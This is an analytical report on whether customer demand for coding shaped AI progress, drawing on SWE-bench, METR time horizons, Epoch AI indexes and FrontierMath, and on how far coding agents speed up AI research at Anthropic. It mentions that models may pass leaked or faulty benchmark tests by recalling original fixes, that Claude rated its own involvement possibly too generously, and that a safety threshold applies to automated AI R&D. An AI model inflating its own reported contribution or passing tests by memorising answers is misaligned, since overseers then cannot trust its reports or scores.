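Even if nobody paid for a coding assistant, AI developers could turn public repositories and their tests into training environments, and could buy other environments with investors' money. They can also score code without consulting users. GitHub used an automatic grader to train a Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit, which let the model learn from far more code than humans had labeled.

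Complaints and accepted suggestions have to come from users, but those users don't have to pay. More than a million people tried the free Copilot preview, and Anthropic's own staff use Claude Code heavily. Before GitHub began training on customers' data under its 2026 terms, it trained on records from Microsoft employees and saw higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. GitHub expects customers' data to cover a wider range of uses. But providing an agent to millions of people is expensive, so an AI developer without coding revenue would struggle to keep collecting live feedback on Cursor's scale.

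Customers also influence which environments developers build or buy. One supplier told Barber and Denain that AI developers look for work that is both valuable and measurable. This fits the training-budget model, which multiplies a skill's value by how easy it is to train. Interviewees saw fast growth in tasks based on office software, such as filing expenses and updating customer records. One thought mathematics tasks might be declining, even though their answers are easy to check. Customer demand could explain that difference, but another interviewee suggested that it arises because training on mathematics carries over less well to other skills. Suppliers also have an interest in describing their newest market as growing.

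Some environments serve AI research directly. Prime Intellect, an AI company that pays outsiders to build environments, has included a task in which a model must train a small language model as quickly as possible. Barber and Denain add that developers build some environments themselves because they have AI research expertise that suppliers may lack. Few buyers of coding assistants need to train language models, so developers' own research needs explain tasks like these better than demand from programmers does.

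## Whether models improved faster at software than at other work

If revenue from programmers steers training, models should have improved faster at software than at work that brings in less money. The advantage should also be largest at Anthropic, which depends heavily on coding income. Test scores show a modest advantage in software for Anthropic's models, but they also show that models improved about as fast at mathematics, which brings in little money.

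### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench, the best-known test of software skill, uses real problem reports from GitHub. Researchers at Princeton collected 2,294 of them, according to Digital Applied (2026). As in the training tasks built from old pull requests, the model receives a report and the project's code from before the repair, then writes its own repair, which must pass tests the model never sees. When the benchmark appeared in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems.

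Some of the original SWE-bench problems were impossible to solve as written, so OpenAI had people check them and released 500 that passed under the name SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then used this set as the standard measure of coding skill. The best score was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August, according to a comment in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95%.

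OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark by then. Progress had slowed to six percentage points in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were at fault. It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions. OpenAI also found that material from the benchmark had leaked into models' training data.

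These figures cast doubt on the highest scores. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems and found faulty tests in about 82. Fable 5 failed only 25 of the 500, so it passed at least 57 of those 82. A model can pass a faulty test by happening to write the solution the test expects or by remembering the original repair.

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale, has largely replaced SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-bench*, a reference page on the benchmark's versions, describes Pro's 731 tasks as harder problems from actively maintained projects, with changes that span several files and solutions that have not leaked. Pro also separates strong models better. Claude Mythos Preview beat the older Claude Opus 4.6 by 13 points on Verified (93.9% to 80.8%) and by 24 points on Pro (77.8% to 53.4%).

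Morph, a company that sells coding tools, lists these scores from a public tracker on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Developer | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | 67.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 54.2% |

Anthropic's lead would be expected from market pull, but some of it may come from the software around the model. Developers usually test a model with their own agent harness. Morph finds that this adds 15 to 30 points compared with Scale's ranking, where every model uses the same harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led that ranking with 59.1%, although Scale had not yet listed the newest Claude models.

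OpenAI has since caught up on some tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that GPT-6 Astra was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of coding agents. Astra led on Terminal-Bench v4.0, which measures how well models work in a terminal.

### How long a task models can finish

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because scoring 80% on an easy test may take less skill than scoring 40% on a hard one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method.

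METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the task's length for a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks β is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 24 minutes, a fifth of its horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues found roughly that ratio when they measured the 80% horizon directly.

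The time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It likens the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, because the people METR hired didn't know the projects beforehand.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and got the same figure for the whole period, but found that growth had recently sped up.

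| METR published | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

The two Opus figures come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The Astra figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year.

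Estimates of the longest horizons are very uncertain. METR had few tasks that took people more than a day, so the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

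METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same gain in skill, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have made progress look faster while models were in the two-to-30-minute range, but it can't explain the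 growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already well beyond 30 minutes.

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much real programming work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR horizons with data OpenAI collected on its own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed.

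*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, suggests that time horizons may be growing so fast because AI developers concentrate on coding. METR's main task set can't test that explanation because it is nearly all software work.

### The same measure in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to other work, using nine existing benchmarks and published scores for models up to early 2025.

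| Work | Benchmark | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and machine learning | METR's own tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
| Mathematics contests | Mock AIME, based on an American school competition | 50 to 200 minutes or more | about 3 months |
| Science questions and programming contests | GPQA and LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | OSWorld and WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning | similar to software |
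| Driving | Tesla's self-driving data | measured differently | about 20 months |

Models improved at software at a middling rate among the kinds of work compared, and slightly faster at mathematics contests. If customers' spending had been the main influence on progress, software should have been clearly ahead. However, the scores come from a period when coding assistants earned little, so the comparison can't show how the billions of dollars in later revenue affected progress.

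The weak results in computer use suggest that demand alone is not enough to produce rapid improvement. Far more people work with forms, spreadsheets and websites than write software, so an agent that could do this work would have a huge market. Yet models were about two years further behind in computer use than in software. At a doubling time of four months, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which fits the measured gap. OSWorld found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. Clicking errors can't fully explain the weak results, because models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a page's contents as text.

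Computer use started far behind software but improved at about the same rate, and it has kept improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports new best results for using computers and browsers.

The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough because METR had to estimate human times for many of them. For the mathematics contest, a METR researcher who had taken the exam several times judged how long each question should take. METR points out that benchmark tasks are almost always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. The comparison left out most of the skills needed for nursing and management, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

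Epoch AI's newer comparison, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tests whether progress sped up after 2023. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of trend to early scores and checked which best predicted later ones. Progress did speed up on three of the four measures: a general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On all three, reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models.

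The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though it also tests coding. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. If coding revenue had raised software skill in general, WeirdML scores should have accelerated too. Epoch AI suggests that developers' reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such a restricted setting. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

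Models do worse on work that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in METR's November tests were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These results don't show that models have improved more slowly at such work.

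There are also signs of fast progress in office work. Artificial Analysis tests models on simulated office projects that would take several weeks and involve thousands of files. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a scale like chess ratings, which means it would win about 63% of comparisons between the two.

### Whether Claude is unusually good at software

Comparing companies avoids some of these problems, because every company can score code automatically. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' scores on dozens of benchmarks. This method combines the scores into a few weighted sums, called components, that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The largest component accounted for about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive, which means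 that a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

The next component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if, relative to their general level, they were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI considered two explanations for why scores mostly rise together. Models may have one underlying ability, so improving it helps with everything. Or they may have many separate abilities, all of which developers train because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI took Claude's profile as mild evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents without this making its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

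The component measures more than software skill. Its largest positive weights were on simulated office jobs, two tests of computer use and a factory-building game. SWE-bench Verified was not among its main benchmarks. The tests with the largest weights all require a model to carry out a long series of steps with tools, which coding agents and other agents both need to do.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five most Claude-like models, came out in June 2024, eight months before the Claude Code preview, so Claude Code's revenue can't have caused its profile. Anthropic's 2021 plan for a coding assistant could explain the profile, as could demand from companies such as Cursor that built products on Claude.

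Epoch AI later began calculating separate indexes for software and mathematics. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates D and α from all the benchmarks, then finds the C that best fits a model's software scores alone. If a model has a general index of 155 and a software index of 160, it does as well on software tests as a model five points better overall. Epoch AI scales both indexes to rise at the same overall pace, so comparing them can show whether one company's models lean toward software, but not whether software has improved faster than mathematics.

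Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better on software than their general level would predict. Claude's weakness in mathematics was fading, with the mathematics indexes of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 within one point of their general indexes.

The advantage in software was still there in September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a general index of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable led on software, with 167 to Astra's 164, although OpenAI described Astra at its launch as "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra's mathematics index of 170 was the highest Epoch AI had recorded.

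These differences are small compared with the pace of progress. GPT-5, which defines 150 on the scale, came out in August 2025, and the best general index rose by 16 points over the next 13 months. At that rate, Fable's three-point lead in software equals about two and a half months of progress. Market pull may explain why Anthropic's models are relatively stronger at software, but most of the improvement in software skill came with a rise in general ability that OpenAI's models shared. Coding revenue may have helped pay for that rise, but it would have done so by letting companies afford more training, not by influencing which skills they chose to train.

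### Mathematics as the low-revenue comparison

Mathematics is the strongest counterexample to the idea that models improve fastest where customers pay most. There are few professional mathematicians, and no major AI product depends on their subscriptions.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's main mathematics benchmark, originally had 300 research-level problems and a harder set of 50 called Tier 4. Problems in the main set can take experts hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the Tier 4 problems it attempted. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June 2026, and OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

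Some of that rise came from corrections to the benchmark. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the original problems and published a corrected version in June, which raised scores for all models. But the corrections can't account for most of an increase from 13% to 98%. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts the best FrontierMath result in September at 94%. He had predicted 32% by the end of the year, and he was more optimistic than most forecasters.

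AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI also credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Mathematicians also use AI in much of their ordinary work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics papers in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April.

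Fable 5's result is some evidence against the view that Claude is weak at mathematics. A Claude model led Tier 4 for part of 2026, even though Anthropic had little to gain from selling to mathematicians. Training for coding may have improved the model's mathematics, or Anthropic may have trained it for mathematics as well.

#### Ease of checking

A program can check the result in both mathematics and code. FrontierMath problems have definite answers, and a proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, can be checked line by line. Epoch AI's newest benchmark consists of 68 open Erdős problems, which models must settle with proofs checked this way.

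Differences in how easily work can be checked explain why models began improving faster at both software and mathematics when reasoning models arrived, and why they remain weaker at judging philosophical arguments. They don't explain why Claude is relatively stronger at software and GPT-6 Astra at mathematics, since Anthropic and OpenAI can each check both. Ease of checking also doesn't give a company a reason to spend money on mathematics, because in the training-budget model a company puts no effort into a skill with no value.

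#### Transfer between code and mathematics

Training for code might directly improve mathematics, in which case coding revenue would have paid for some of the progress in both. Coding and mathematics both involve long chains of exact reasoning in which one mistake can ruin the result. A model can also write programs to test a mathematical idea. In the October 2025 trial reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, models could run code while working on the problems.

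Benchmark scores are consistent with transfer but don't establish it. Epoch AI found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Models that do well on one type of benchmark therefore tend to do well on others. But scores would also rise together if companies trained each skill separately and improved them all over time. Epoch AI cautions that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations.

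The earlier Claude models are evidence against strong transfer, because they were skilled agents but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except for extra coding tasks for one of them, and compare their mathematics scores. Published benchmark scores can't replace that experiment, since each company changes many parts of its training at once.

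#### Prestige

AI developers also benefit from their models' mathematical ability in ways other than selling it. A proof of a famous conjecture attracts press coverage, investors and researchers, and it may persuade businesses that a model can handle their own difficult problems. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. It also included GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score in the first paragraph of the model's announcement. These choices suggest that OpenAI sees a benefit in being good at mathematics.

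Counting prestige as demand, however, would make market pull almost impossible to disprove, because any skill a company advertises could then count as a response to the market. Market pull here refers to customer payments, so prestige is better treated as a separate reason to train a skill, alongside a company's own research needs.

Ease of checking and prestige together explain the progress in mathematics better than either does alone, because easy checking made the training possible and prestige made it worthwhile. Transfer from code may also have contributed. The same two factors could have produced much of the progress in software even if programmers had paid little, so the speed of that progress is weak evidence of market pull. Anthropic's persistent lean toward software is better evidence, though its effect is small.

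Legal drafting would be a more useful comparison than mathematics, because customers pay for it but programs can't easily score it. On OpenAI's launch page for Astra, an executive at Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, calls Astra a significant improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. But a customer endorsement chosen by the seller is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether models are improving faster at legal work or at software.

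## How much software skill carries over to AI research

Much of AI research consists of writing and fixing software, so a coding agent that does this for customers can also do it for researchers. The evidence for this direct help is strong. Training on software might also improve a model's research judgement, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### The tasks that make up AI research

David Owen interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). They broke their work down in similar ways: forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They generally expected engineering tasks such as coding and debugging to drive automation over the following five years.

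In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic likewise divides AI development into engineering and research, and counts interpreting results as research. Customers give coding agents plenty of practice at engineering and much less at research:

| Part of AI research | Practice in commercial coding work | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | Constant | Few customers need code that trains language models |
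| Debugging | Constant | A fault in training may cause slightly worse results and no error message |
| Building infrastructure | Frequent | Few customers run thousands of AI chips |
| Running experiments | Some | Software tests often take minutes, but a training run can take weeks |
| Reading ambiguous results | Little | Software tests usually either pass or fail |
| Choosing questions | Little | The customer sets the goal |
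| Allocating scarce computing power | Little | Few customers have to choose between training runs that cost millions |

Debugging carries over most directly. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect two or three days. A bank would need the same skill to fix a payment system that kept crashing.

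Practice on bug reports prepares an agent less well for interpreting experimental results, because it rarely involves deciding what to do after an ambiguous one. Suppose a new training method raises a model's score from 61% to 62% on a test with 1,000 questions. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.5 points, so the method may have done nothing. The researcher has to decide whether to repeat the experiment, try the method on a larger model or give up on the idea.

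Anthropic has tried to measure how much of this work Claude already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such a measure for all leading AI developers. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full AI autonomy.

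By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude rated its own involvement, so the ratings could be too generous. It is also unclear whether the other 74% includes the decisions that set the pace of research.

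### How much faster coding can make research

If coding takes up a share p of research time and agents make it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time that everything else takes, and p/s is the coding time that remains. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and half of that is coding, so p is 0.5. If agents make coding ten times as fast, the five weeks of coding shrink to half a week. The project then takes five and a half weeks, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other five weeks would remain, so the project could be at most twice as fast.

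| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

Once agents are fast, the share of research time they speed up (p) matters much more than further gains in their speed. If p is 0.5, increasing agents' speed-up on that share from 10 to 100 times raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.0 times.

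Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. As Claude produced more code, human review time became a new bottleneck. Review is part of software work, but it belongs in the formula's coding time only if agents speed it up too. Anthropic has since added an automated reviewer that checks every proposed change.

The formula assumes a fixed mix of coding and other work, but researchers can change the mix when code becomes easier to produce. Instead of spending a day debating which of five methods to try, they can have agents build all five. Each discovery then takes more code and less thought, and research can go past the limit of two.

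### What eight times as much code means

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

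METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if coding originally took half of research time and the mix of work stayed fixed, research could go at most twice as fast and would use at most twice as much code. The eightfold increase in code at Anthropic would be impossible under those assumptions, so either its staff changed how they work or much of the extra code adds little.

Kwa therefore uses a model in which code can partly replace other work. In its simplest version, research output is:

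Output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa asked people what value seemed reasonable and uses 0.5, roughly the median answer. If the amount of code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

That result barely changes if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, where a higher number means easier substitution:

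| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up that would explain the eightfold rise | Share of time now spent coding | Overall speed-up of a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The overall gain is about the same whether it is hard or easy to substitute coding for other research work. If it is hard, researchers spend most of their time on other things, so only an enormous coding speed-up could produce eight times as much code. If it is easy, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough.

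Kwa's estimate depends much more on whether the new code is as valuable as the old. Agents may use more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR experiment, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with high-stakes code, and then puts the researcher's speed-up at 1.8 to 2.1 times.

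Wordiness probably doesn't explain most of the recent growth, though. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it. Over the next two quarters, it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level. Kwa has heard that the newer models are not much wordier.

Agents also write code that people would never have bothered to write. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have used them to build a diagram of all the tasks in a project. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of API errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. It surely helped customers, but it didn't necessarily help anyone discover a better way to train a model. Anthropic's figure for merged code covers the whole company, so it includes product work like this.

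Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's note described a different experience in product development, where agents let their team test more ideas at lower cost, but good ideas turned up about as often as before.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the real gain to be somewhat lower.

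People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) now believes that programmers probably do work faster with AI, but it has only weak evidence of how much, because lower pay may have changed who took part in its later experiment and tasks are difficult to time when someone runs several agents at once. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and how it framed its questions.

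Surveys can also fail to separate speed from value. METR (2026) asks about the two separately in its survey of AI users. If an agent lets a researcher make ten charts in the time one used to take, the researcher works ten times as fast. But if the team needed only one chart, the other nine are worth very little.

OpenAI has published a different measure of its researchers' agent use. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) relays that the heaviest users, the top 10%, went from about $1,000 worth of agent use a day at the start of summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth using heavily, but this measures an input to research, not its output.

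### Whether computing power for experiments sets the limit

Faster coding doesn't give a team more chips. If a team has 1,000 chips and each experiment uses 100 of them for a week, it can run ten experiments a week. If agents write the code for 100 experiments in that week, 90 of them have to wait.

Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes this limit:

Research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

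If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research only about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require making them 3.5 times as productive. This may explain why Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress, even though its staff reported large gains. Anthropic added that the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not research judgement.

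One reply is that agents can reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Anthropic tests each model it releases by having it speed up code that trains a small AI system, and the code must still pass the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Even if agents only halved the computing power each experiment needs, the team with 1,000 chips could run 20 experiments a week.

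The figure of 52 comes from a test in which the starting code had a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up for real training. Engineers have presumably already removed the easiest inefficiencies from the code they use for expensive training runs. But the scores of different models on the same test show a large gain in a skill that saves computing power.

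Companies are also adding chips. Kwa estimates that computing power triples every year, which alone raises research input by about 1.6 times a year under Greenblatt's formula. Researchers can get more out of the same chips by dropping unpromising experiments early, but agents can help with that only if they have some judgement about which ones are promising.

### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

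METR tried to measure directly how fast models improve, which code volume and staff surveys don't show, and published the results on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied free tokens for the work.

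METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.

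Leaving out Anthropic's unreleased models also lowers the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Outsiders who see only public models could therefore miss some of the acceleration. Even Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

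METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

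METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This partly addresses the concern about computing power, but readers can't check the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

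#### What a doubled pace implies for researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's result how much AI must have sped up the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose more computing power supplies 40 points of progress a year and better methods supply 60. To double the total from 100 to 200 without faster growth in computing power, better methods have to supply 160, or 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

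Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI adds only work, the work has to increase by the square of the desired gain. A two- to threefold gain therefore requires AI to make researchers roughly four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because researchers find the easiest improvements early and each later one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

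This is much higher than Kwa's July estimate of 2.5, though Kwa counted only coding agents and used figures several months older. The answer also depends on METR's starting figure. If progress was only 1.4 times as fast, better methods would have to supply 100 points instead of 60, or about 1.7 times as much. Squaring that gives 2.8, close to Kwa's figure. The public evidence therefore fits anything from a moderate speed-up to a very large one.

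METR's assessment is the best evidence that AI helps AI research overall, but weaker evidence of how much commercial coding skill contributes. Anthropic's staff use agents for planning and analysis as well as code, and developers also train models on tasks taken from AI research. The index mostly measures tasks with clear answers, and faster progress on those doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic is getting better at finding new ideas.

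Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to the same question through a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress to at least twice the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

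### How models perform on tests of research work

Benchmarks can show more directly which research tasks models can do. OpenAI's MLE-bench (Chan and colleagues, 2024) consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The model receives data, trains a smaller model on it and submits predictions for scoring. The best agent in the original paper earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. These competitions are close to commercial software work because the organisers choose the problem and a program calculates the score.

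Wijk and colleagues at METR designed RE-Bench (2024) to compare agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per attempt, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions quickly, but people made better use of extra time.

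PaperBench, from Starace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), tests whether a model can reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, which involves understanding each paper, writing the code and running the experiments. The benchmark divides the task into 8,316 smaller requirements, so a model earns credit for partial success. The best agent scored 21% on average. On three of the papers, people with or working toward doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1 model.

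Models have since improved rapidly at this kind of work. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to confirm the results. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to a perfect score fifteen months later. CORE-Bench is easier than PaperBench because the model starts with the original code and can do well through careful debugging.

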